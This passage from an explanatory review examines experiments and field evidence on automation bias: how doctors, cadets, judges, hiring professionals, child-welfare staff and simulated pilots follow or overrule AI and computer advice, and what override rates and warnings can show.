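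Doctors given sound AI advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. Their average scores on a broader measure of diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The second group received flawed advice on only half of its cases, so its average understates the effect of that advice. If these doctors did as well as the others on the three cases with sound advice, they put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. That would be a fall of nearly 30 points, but they would still have got most of those cases right.

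The trial's conclusion is that wrong advice degrades doctors' performance even after AI training. However, the comparison was with doctors who received correct advice, and no group worked without advice, so some of the difference may be due to correct advice improving performance. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so how much the training helped, if at all, is unknown.

An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found the opposite problem. Doctors given a language model did not do significantly better than doctors given only conventional resources, although the model alone outscored the doctors who had it. These doctors may have rejected good advice, or their questions may have drawn worse answers than the model could give. A hospital that introduces such a model may therefore benefit too little from its correct answers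 while still suffering from its errors, as also happened in the face matching experiments.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit, then identified ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

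After each answer, the cadets usually received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. The cadets could then keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues used a comparison group of 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had taken the same test in 2022. These people had taken part in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024.

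On the easier pictures, participants could see enough to check the advice. When the AI was wrong about these pictures, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%), and the public did so 18.2% of the time (15.0% to 21.3%). The paper also gives rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are lower because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

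The cadets' advantage may be larger than it looks. Only someone whose first answer is right can switch to a wrong one, and the cadets probably gave more right first answers, because they had identified 77% of the practice pictures correctly, compared with 52% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the difference, although they acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the role of experience with AI. Neither knowledge and experience of AI nor trust in it predicted who followed wrong advice after they controlled for which group a person belonged to.

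Differences in effort may also explain the gap. The public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would produce with two possible answers, and a person who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. But practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice either. The groups also differed in nationality, and the tests were three years apart, during which AI changed rapidly. The comparison is good evidence that these cadets deferred less, but it only weakly supports any explanation of the difference.

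Horowitz and Kahn's original survey found that deference followed a Dunning–Kruger pattern, named after the tendency of people with a little knowledge to overrate it. The newer analysis did not find this pattern, but it was much smaller and covered only young, educated people, so the pattern could still hold across the whole population. Only 25 of the original survey's 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly, so it provides little evidence about people who know a lot about AI.

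In the full survey, people also switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. Among the cadets the difference was negligible (6.5% and 6.1%), similar to Howard and colleagues' result for labelled faces.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and the public were equally prone to reject correct AI advice, at 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. This conclusion is doubtful. The cadets' figure is 229 of 516 trials, but the advice should have been right in only about half of them, or 258. To reject correct advice 229 times, the cadets would have needed a wrong first answer in nearly nine out of ten of those 258 trials, although they had got 77% right during practice. More likely, the count includes trials in which cadets already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

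Under-reliance can be dangerous in the armed forces. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### Careless participants and low stakes

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews research on AI systems that explain their advice, and argues that people in experiments may follow wrong advice mainly because nothing depends on their answers. Nine of the studies found automation bias and four did not. The results varied mostly according to who took part and what they had to do.

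| Participants and task | Found automation bias | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Online crowd workers on unfamiliar tasks | 5 | 0 |
| Experts on a task outside their normal work | 2 | 0 |
| Experts on a task from their normal work | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |

The counts are approximate, because the first column adds up to ten rather than nine and the survey lists one of the nine studies twice, but the pattern is still striking. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, and many of them were judging matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in these studies comes from participants who had no reason to review the advice properly.

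The public's practice scores in the aircraft test are consistent with this, and the argument should make agencies wary of forecasts based on crowd workers. But the number of studies for and against is weak evidence of the effect's size. Experiments with experts are often small, because experts are hard to recruit, and a small study can easily miss a moderate effect. Even if a study of a handful of clinicians finds no automation bias, clinicians may still miss enough of the AI's errors to worry a hospital.

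The studies differed in their tasks as well as their participants. Most of those that found automation bias had participants make predictions, which Ziadeh and Knoche consider harder than judgements about the present. The crowd workers may have deferred because they were careless, they lacked expertise or the question was difficult.

Carelessness among paid survey participants can't explain all the other evidence, because some of it comes from professionals. Dratsch's radiologists were reading mammograms, which is part of their normal work, and were much less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. Dror's fingerprint examiners favoured whichever print was at the top of a shuffled list.

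Still, no patient's treatment depended on the answers in these medical experiments, and doctors may check more carefully when a mistake could harm someone.

Error rates are another reason behaviour at work might differ. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, and in the Pakistani trial, one group received wrong advice in half of its cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. So these experiments may understate deference at work, even if their participants care less about the outcome.

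### Confidence, effort and claims about the system

People who are sure of their own answer tend to rely less on the system, but the size of the effect varies between experiments. In Hua's face matching experiment, participants switched far more often after a guess than after an answer they had called definite. Among the pathology staff, each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale lowered reliance by only 0.03, on a 0-to-1 measure similar to the weight of advice. Experience was grouped into four bands, and each step up lowered reliance by 0.06, so staff with over 15 years' experience relied on the AI about 0.18 less than staff with under five.

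The measure counts any change of estimate as reliance, even a change away from the AI's advice. If a pathologist's first estimate is 30%, the AI's estimate is 60% and the pathologist's final estimate is 20%, the formula gives a reliance of 0.2. Some of the recorded reliance may therefore be ordinary inconsistency, which might also be greater among less experienced staff.

By contrast, each extra point of confidence after seeing the advice went with 0.08 more reliance. Average confidence rose from 3.30 without the AI to 3.64 with it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling more confident when AI is present may increase reliance on it. The reverse seems at least as likely, since people may feel surer of an answer because a computer gave a similar one.

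Deference also depends on how much effort it takes to check the advice. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people depend on AI more when a decision involves more variables and when no extreme value makes the answer obvious. With images, a reviewer can often check a marked spot by looking at it. But checking for anything the system missed requires examining the whole image, and tired reviewers may look only at the marked areas. A system that marks problems may therefore increase omission errors while making commission errors easier to avoid.

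Time pressure raised average reliance in the pathology experiment from 0.48 to 0.54. Participants abandoned 19 correct judgements both with and without the countdown, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this to mean that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. With so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

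Military users may face much greater pressure. Kahn and colleagues report that one US Army unit used an AI system called Maven to identify targets with 20 people, matching the performance of an operation that needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If those 20 people receive as many possible targets as the larger staff did, each has far more to check, and even skilled people may not have time to use their skills.

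What people are told about the system can also affect how often they follow its advice. The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. Among the public, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. The overall switching rates in the paper's tables are about twice as high as those in its text, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact figures.

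Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Preferring a tested system is sensible, but in this experiment both kinds of advice were equally likely to be wrong, so the description did not help the cadets decide when to switch. They were responding to a claim about testing that they could not check. If a supplier overstated its testing, people who respond to such claims might be misled more than people who ignore them.

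A rating for each piece of advice may be more useful than a general claim about the system. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests, and an accuracy rating and coloured traffic light for its advice on each case. The researchers derived the rating from three language models of different families. The group that saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

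Carragher and Hancock had found no benefit from stating a face matching system's overall accuracy, so the benefit here may have come from the ratings for individual cases. The trial can't confirm this because the same doctors saw both kinds of information. The doctors may also have deferred to the traffic light instead of examining the advice more critically. Deferring to the light would work well for errors that researchers insert, which other models are unlikely to make. It would work less well when several models make the same mistake, because the light could then be green for a wrong diagnosis.

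## Risk scores and recommendations in courts and public agencies

Researchers could compare the pathologists' estimates with the true percentage of tumour cells, and the cadets' answers with the aircraft in the picture. Officials who use risk scores rarely have such an answer. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, or a hotline worker deciding whether to investigate a family, gets a computer's forecast of something that hasn't happened yet, and the decision may prevent anyone from learning whether the forecast was right.

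### Why deference is harder to judge here

Suppose a score rates a defendant as high-risk and the judge keeps him in jail until his trial. Nobody learns whether he would have missed a court date or committed a burglary if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes are known only for the people whom officials released.

A judge who releases someone against a risk tool's advice may later learn that it was a mistake, because the person can be rearrested or miss a court date. If she detains someone against the advice, that evidence never appears, so neither she nor a researcher studying her records can tell whether the detention was a mistake.

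If a tool puts a man's risk of reoffending at 30%, it predicts that about 3 in 10 people like him will reoffend. If he does reoffend, that doesn't show that the score was wrong or that the judge should have ignored it. Forecasting errors show up mainly across many similar cases, or when somebody discovers that the software miscalculated the score.

Officials also have to consider things that the tool doesn't forecast. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note that child-welfare workers must consider their agency's resources and whether it has recently investigated the same family. A worker may believe a high score and still decide against another visit. Her decision counts as an override even though she hasn't under-relied on the forecast.

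It is hard to show that software biased someone's decision when people disagree about what an unbiased decision would have been. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, gives the example of hiring software whose supplier and user may define fairness differently. The paper concludes that expert testimony is for now the only viable way to prove automation bias.

It may be impossible to tell whether someone deferred in a single decision, but researchers can look for deference across many. If they randomly choose who sees an AI output, and those who see it decide differently on average, the output has changed decisions. This is evidence of deference even if nobody knows the right answers. Showing that the decisions got worse still requires a standard of what is right.

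*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) applies this approach to a randomised trial that Imai and colleagues ran with real judges. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with other considerations, such as how much risk the jurisdiction will tolerate, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. A judge who rejects the recommendation may therefore accept the scores but disagree with the local policy on risk.

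The trial had no cases decided by the recommendation alone, which makes it harder to tell whether the judges improved on the tool. The judge's choice also didn't fully determine who went free, since some defendants can pay cash bail and others can't.

### Lay people and pretrial scores

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, avoided some of these difficulties by using old cases. They took US court records of 47,141 defendants whom judges had released before trial, so they knew which ones had later missed court or been arrested again (about 30%). They used these records to build a risk score from five facts about each defendant: age, type of offence, earlier failures to appear, and numbers of past arrests and convictions.

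The score was not very accurate, but it was about as accurate as those that US courts use. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who didn't, it would rate the first as riskier about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers recruited 554 participants online. Each read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the risk in steps of 10 percentage points. One group also saw the score. The researchers paid each participant $2, plus up to $2 more for accurate estimates.

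Green and Chen measured how far the score moved people's estimates for each defendant:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it).

This works like the weight of advice, but it compares separate groups of people, so nobody has to answer before seeing the output.

People who saw the score made less accurate predictions than the score did. They also judged their own performance poorly, since the more confident participants tended to do worse. Their opinions of the score's accuracy and fairness were unrelated to its actual accuracy and fairness.

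The score's effect on estimates also depended on the defendant's race. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, it raised them 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a higher risk than the score when the defendant was Black. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 22% to 30% of estimates would be an increase of about 36%.

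The researchers left race out of the score, but participants could see it in the profiles, as a judge could in court, and they appear to have factored it into their estimates. But the profiles described real people, who could differ in their records as well as their race, so the comparison is less clean than one between profiles identical except for race. The participants were also lay people making estimates for a small bonus, and judges may behave differently.

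Participants in this experiment only estimated risk, whereas a judge must also weigh it against the harm of jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), Green and Chen asked whether seeing a score makes people care more about reducing risk and less about other goals. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, NeurIPS's summary of an AI conference talk on their pretrial and lending experiments, reports that participants did become more risk-averse.

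If officials react in the same way, a score could improve their forecasts but make their decisions worse. A judge might lower her estimate of a defendant's risk from 40% to a more accurate 30%, but still detain him because seeing the score made a 30% risk seem unacceptable. Comparing her estimate with the score wouldn't reveal this effect on her decision.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

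People may also follow advice that fits a stereotype or their existing views and set aside advice that doesn't. Researchers call this selective adherence.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias by asking participants to assess teachers. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiment found no evidence of automation bias.

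In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The effect was about the same for algorithms and human experts. An agency that looked only at the average across all teachers would have missed this difference and concluded that its staff used the advice sensibly.

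Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this pattern when they repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, so it may not be general. They ran that test soon after a scandal over an algorithm that Dutch authorities had used to check childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the civil servants may also differ from the earlier participants in other ways.

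*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. The paper describes this as partly beneficial, because officers who use their own judgement can correct a faulty system. But if an officer's judgement is biased, a fair system won't correct it.

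Someone who follows advice only when they already agree with it isn't deferring, because they would have made the same decision without it. The advice may still do harm, since an unsure officer may act on a hunch once a computer appears to support it. A count of accepted recommendations doesn't distinguish that officer from those who had no doubts or those who had no view of their own.

### Professionals who hire and lend

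In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a biased system from discriminating. The experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, included 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

The researchers had first recruited 528 "applicants" from the public. Applicants added up sums for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers trained AI systems to predict who would do well at each task. The "generic" version, whose inputs included gender and nationality, favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

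Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from the fair AI, and some received them from the generic AI. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

| Help from AI | Choices between men and women | Choices between Germans and Italians |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
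| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Discriminated against Italians |

Professionals didn't follow either AI very much. Even when an AI rated one applicant well above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by following every recommendation, and those with AI earned no more than those without. Yet the generic AI changed their preference for women into a preference for men. A small influence in the same direction on every choice can change who gets hired, even if reviewers often don't follow the recommendations.

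Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. The EU Policy Lab (2025), a policy team at the Commission, concludes from this that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion, but it gave the reviewers little reason to prevent discrimination. It paid them according to how well the applicants they chose had done the task, with no reward for preventing discrimination. The reviewers also barely followed either AI, which makes it hard to detect whether they followed one more than the other.

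The payments do resemble a common situation at work. In interviews afterwards, volunteers from the experiment saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for more guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on the outcomes of their decisions, without which reviewers can't tell whether their overrides were right.

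The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it. The researchers had worried that prejudiced reviewers might use even a fair AI to discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of this. The fair AI didn't remove those preferences either, and someone who preferred German applicants could still override it.

### Judges who set scores aside

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment in every pretrial release decision. According to an evaluation summarised by Green and Chen, the tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the share judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level.

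Judges followed at most 35 of every 90 recommendations in a defendant's favour, even if every defendant released without payment had one. They rejected at least 61%, so they were much more willing to disagree than the participants in face matching experiments, who overruled perhaps one correct output in seven.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, also found that judges often departed from risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that researchers broadly agree that the scores have reduced jailing less than reformers hoped at least largely because judges differ so much in how often they comply.

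These rates show that judges don't automatically accept a computer's recommendations, but not whether they were right to refuse them. If most of the Kentucky defendants who stayed in jail would have returned to court as promised, the judges were under-relying on the tool. But the judges may have had information about the defendants that the tool lacked. We can't determine which is true from the records alone because of the selective labels problem.

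A judge may also be named in newspapers if she releases a man against advice and he commits a murder, whereas few people will ever hear about a man who stayed in jail needlessly. This would push judges towards overruling recommendations to release. But it can't explain everything, because judges leaned towards leniency in a study of sentencing in Maryland that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. Human mistakes had made some recommended sentences too long and others too short. Judges tended to discount the ones that were too long, and were more likely to go along with mistakenly short sentences for violent offences.

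### A software fault at a child-welfare hotline

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides the clearest field evidence that officials can catch a system's mistakes. In August 2016, the county introduced a risk tool for the staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to "screen in" each call, which means sending someone to investigate. The tool rates each case from 1 to 20, using records such as earlier child-welfare contact and criminal history. If the score for the risk that a child will enter foster care reaches 18, the label "mandatory screen-in" appears, but staff can still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

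The county later discovered that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so staff had seen scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff did.

| What appeared on the screen | Share of cases that staff screened in |
|---|---|
| All "mandatory" labels | 66% |
| "Mandatory" labels that resulted from a miscalculation | 57% |
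| Scores of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Other scores of 11 to 15 | about 30% |

Staff therefore rejected 43% of the mistaken "mandatory" labels, compared with 34% of all such labels. This difference is evidence of judgement, since people who followed the screen blindly would have treated both alike, but it is modest. If a tenth of the labels were mistaken, staff accepted about 67% of the correct ones and 57% of the mistaken ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.26 for telling them apart.

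Staff were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When a case should have had a "mandatory" label, they screened it in about equally often regardless of what the tool displayed, even if the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. They noticed little when scores were too high, except in the top range. This imbalance may be sensible, because missing a child in danger is usually worse than making an unnecessary visit.

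Later events suggest the staff were right to be concerned about the cases whose scores were too low. Among screened-in cases with scores of 11 to 15, investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, and to 15% of the others. But this comparison includes only investigated families, and an investigator's decision to open a case is itself a judgement.

Staff did respond to the tool. Before its introduction, they screened in 58% of the cases that would have received a "mandatory" label, and afterwards they screened in 71%. This rise is puzzling if such cases were treated the same whether or not the label appeared. Perhaps staff learned from using the tool which kinds of family history it associated with high risk, and then looked for those histories themselves.

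These errors were unusually easy to catch. Staff could still look up the correct family history in the county's data system, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that both helped, and say they don't know whether staff who started later would do as well.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes another helpful feature. The worker who took the call collected information, assessed the danger to the child and recommended what to do before she ran the tool. She then passed everything to a supervisor, who made the final decision. Because the worker had made her recommendation without seeing the score, a badly wrong score would often conflict with it.

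The scores in this study were wrong because the software had calculated them from false information, and staff could see the true information. If the tool drew the wrong conclusion from true information, the data system would contain nothing to contradict the score. The study is good evidence that experienced staff can catch errors caused by false inputs, but it provides little evidence about whether they can catch the model's own mistakes.

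### What a very low override rate can prove

Some agencies report far fewer overrides. Catalonia's prison service uses a tool called RisCanvi to rate how likely prisoners are to reoffend, and staff can change the rating. A system that Poland has since abandoned sorted unemployed people into categories that determined what help they could get, and job-centre clerks could change the category. Staff in both places hardly ever made changes, and critics often cite the two systems as examples of a human check that is only a formality.

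The critics may be right, but reviewers with the same override rate can catch very different shares of errors, as Anna and Ben did. What a low rate does provide is a ceiling on how many errors staff can have caught:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ share of outputs that are wrong.

If a system is wrong in 10% of cases and staff override 1% of its outputs, they caught at most a tenth of its errors, even if every override was justified. An agency with these rates would be wrong to say that its staff catch most errors, and the rates are enough to show this without a study of individual decisions. If the system is wrong in only 0.5% of cases, staff with the same override rate could have caught every error.

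To use the ceiling, an agency needs a rough estimate of how often its system is wrong, and agencies that forecast behaviour find this hardest to establish. If a prisoner rated low-risk reoffends, that alone doesn't make the rating an error that staff could have caught. A sensible standard might be how often a second official, given the same file without the rating, would have placed the prisoner in a different category. This would measure disagreement between people as well as the tool's errors, so the agency would also need to know how often two officials disagree.

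A low override rate can't show that staff deferred, since they may have reached the same view independently or disagreed without leaving a record. Many risk tools in child welfare have been checklists that staff fill in themselves, according to Cheng and colleagues. A worker who thinks the result is too high can go back and change an answer, such as one about the family's attitude. The log then shows that she accepted the output, even though she changed her answer to get it.

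Others may disagree but say nothing, because they must give a written reason for rejecting an output but not for accepting it, or because they fear blame if the tool turns out to be right. Allegheny's staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" case and still closed a third of them, so such a requirement doesn't always make people follow the tool. Its effect may depend on whether supervisors usually approve these requests.

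Staff might also override ratings far more often in one direction than the other. Suppose a tool rates 900 prisoners as low-risk and 100 as high-risk, and staff raise 2 of the low ratings and lower 8 of the high ones. The overall override rate is 1%, but the rate for high ratings is 8%. Publishing only the overall rate hides this difference, even though people with high ratings have the most to lose from an error.

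### When overruling is uneven

Even when a system treats groups evenly, reviewers can introduce discrimination by overruling it more often for one group. Alex Albright (2019) studied this among judges in Kentucky. According to Cheng and colleagues, she found that judges who had risk scores imposed cash bail more unequally than if they had followed the recommendations, and more unequally than judges had before. They did so by overruling some recommendations to release people without bail. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the judges overruled low and moderate risk ratings more often when the defendant was Black.

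The gap also grew because judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often. This can harm Black defendants even if every judge treats everyone in her own court alike. Suppose the tool recommends release for everybody in two counties. The judge in the first county follows 60% of the recommendations and has 900 white and 100 Black defendants. The judge in the second follows 30% and has 500 of each. Across both counties, 49% of white defendants and 35% of Black defendants go free, but checking each judge separately would reveal no discrimination.

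The Kentucky evidence is not entirely consistent, because the earlier evaluation that Green and Chen summarise found that the tool did not affect racial disparities. If Albright is right, Black defendants there would have done better had judges deferred to the tool more.

In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff decisions narrowed the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced. Using two years of records, Cheng and colleagues calculated that the tool alone would have selected Black children for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

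Staff said in interviews that they considered each family's whole situation and adjusted for what the tool couldn't consider. This probably explains part of why the gap narrowed, but it would also have narrowed if staff had departed from the tool for reasons unrelated to race. If 45% of decisions had followed the tool and the rest had been unrelated to either the tool or race, a 20-point gap would have shrunk to 9 points. The narrower gap therefore doesn't prove that staff had recognised which of the tool's ratings were unfair.

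A smaller racial gap in investigation rates may not be fairer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a higher rate for one group might be justified if more of its children were in danger or needed help. They also found that the tool was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict, such as a child's later entry into foster care, but staff were deciding with other outcomes in mind. A county would therefore conclude that staff made its decisions worse if it judged them only by the tool's outcomes, and better if it looked only at the racial gap.

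## Does telling people the decision is theirs change what they do

Hospitals, courts and police forces often rely on a sentence such as "this result is advisory and the final decision is yours". Most experiments can't show whether this has any effect because the researchers tell every participant something similar. Howard and colleagues asked all their volunteers for their own judgement of the labelled faces, and Carragher and Hancock told participants to correct the system when they thought it was wrong. People in both experiments still followed some wrong outputs, but how much they would have deferred without these instructions is unknown.

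In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems at once, participants took a short quiz before the 50 prediction tasks, with questions such as whether they could change their prediction after seeing the advice. The quiz is good practice in a study that isn't about the effect of people's belief in their own authority, because confused participants would make the results harder to interpret. But if everyone starts with the same belief about their authority, the results can't show whether that belief matters.

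### A comparison that would isolate the instruction

To test the instruction itself, researchers would randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same cases and AI outputs. The only difference would be that they tell one group its answers are final and the other that a supervisor will see its answers and then decide. Telling the second group nothing about who decides would be a weak test, since people who have to give an answer will probably assume that it counts. The researchers would compare how often each group caught wrong outputs and how often it overrode correct ones, and ask participants afterwards whether they felt the decision had been theirs.

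To detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of wrong outputs people catch, such an experiment would need about 1,600 judgments of wrong outputs in each group. That is 80 people judging 20 wrong outputs each, or more people if some are consistently more trusting than others.

None of the face matching, medical, military or administrative experiments described earlier made this comparison. Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline offers a hint from the opposite case, where a label implied that staff had no choice. Staff often closed cases labelled "mandatory", so they seem to have acted on their actual authority rather than the label.

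A notice that an output is advisory can combine up to four messages: that reviewers make the decision (authority), that the system can be wrong (fallibility), that reviewers will have to justify what they did (accountability), and that they must check certain things before acting (procedure). Researchers have tested the last three more directly than the first.

### A flight simulation with a fallible aid

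Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their NASA colleague Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target while watching a map and gauges. When the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the correct button.

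Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. It handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information. They also said all the other instruments were 100% accurate, so students who saw a gauge disagree with the aid knew to believe the gauge.

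| Events | Average correct, with the aid | Average correct, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 follows from the other published averages. Students without the aid saw no wrong instructions, so they apparently got full marks on those six events.

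Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

The students still did better overall because the aid was usually right. But a student who always followed it would have scored 88, so the students' own judgement added less than one correct response in 100.

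The students had understood the warning. All of those with the aid remembered that the instruments were accurate. Three said that the aid was 100% reliable, but even they estimated that it had sometimes failed. On average, students thought it was right about 82% of the time, when it was actually right about 94% of the time, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. A more strongly worded warning would therefore probably have made little difference.

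The students' questionnaire answers give some indirect evidence about authority. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of its wrong instructions (a strong correlation, 0.66). People may check more when they feel the job is still theirs, but the students answered after the flights, so those who had followed the aid may just have been describing what they had done. Students who thought the aid was often wrong followed fewer wrong instructions (a correlation of −0.44), according to the table in Skitka's report, although the report's text gives the opposite relationship.

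Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a similar result with professional pilots on simulated flights. Researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire, but when the computer gave a false fire warning, virtually all of them shut down the engine. Afterwards they said that such a warning wasn't enough by itself and that leaving the engine running would have been safer. These pilots knew and accepted that a warning needs confirmation, unlike the British police users who did not know that a match isn't identification evidence.

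### Telling people to check

Skitka's group then gave 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs, different instructions about checking. The researchers told all of them that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always accurate.

| Instruction | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 (64%) |
| You must check every instruction from the aid | 3.31 (55%) |
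| You must check, with an explanation of omission and commission errors | 2.59 (43%) |

The figures only partly support Skitka's conclusion that explaining the errors helped and that "must check" alone did not. With about 32 crews (one student or a pair) in each group, the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of a little under one wrong instruction. The students who heard the explanation clearly did better than those who heard only that they could check. But they followed only 0.72 fewer wrong instructions than the "must check" group, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling students they must check may also have had a moderate benefit that the experiment was too small to detect.

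Besides the machine, the explanation covered people's tendency to over-rely on computer aids, the two kinds of error that result and how to avoid them. It may have been more useful than a general warning because it showed students what their own mistake would look like.

Half of the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, but this had no detectable effect. A word that appears every time can't show people when checking matters, and they may soon stop reading it.

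Neither the prompt nor any of the training significantly reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. The prompt failed here because nothing appeared on the screen when the aid missed an event. Even students told to watch the instruments when the aid was silent did no better.

The closest thing to a test of authority is the comparison between students who flew alone and students who flew in pairs. A student flying alone had sole responsibility for monitoring the aircraft, whereas the researchers told the students in a pair that they were both responsible. Pairs made about as many errors as individuals, so sharing responsibility may make little difference. But having a second person watching should have reduced errors, although that student was also busy with multiplication problems. The benefit of having help and the harm of sharing responsibility may have cancelled out.

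A procedure built into the task might change what people do more than an instruction would. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically. The paper checklist may have reduced shutdowns because completing it required the crew to check the aircraft's condition themselves. But the crews without it also received a computer's diagnosis, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the procedure.

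### Warnings and disclaimers on AI advice

Many AI products carry a notice that the system can make mistakes. This warning gives reviewers a reason to trust every output a little less, but doesn't help them identify which outputs are wrong.

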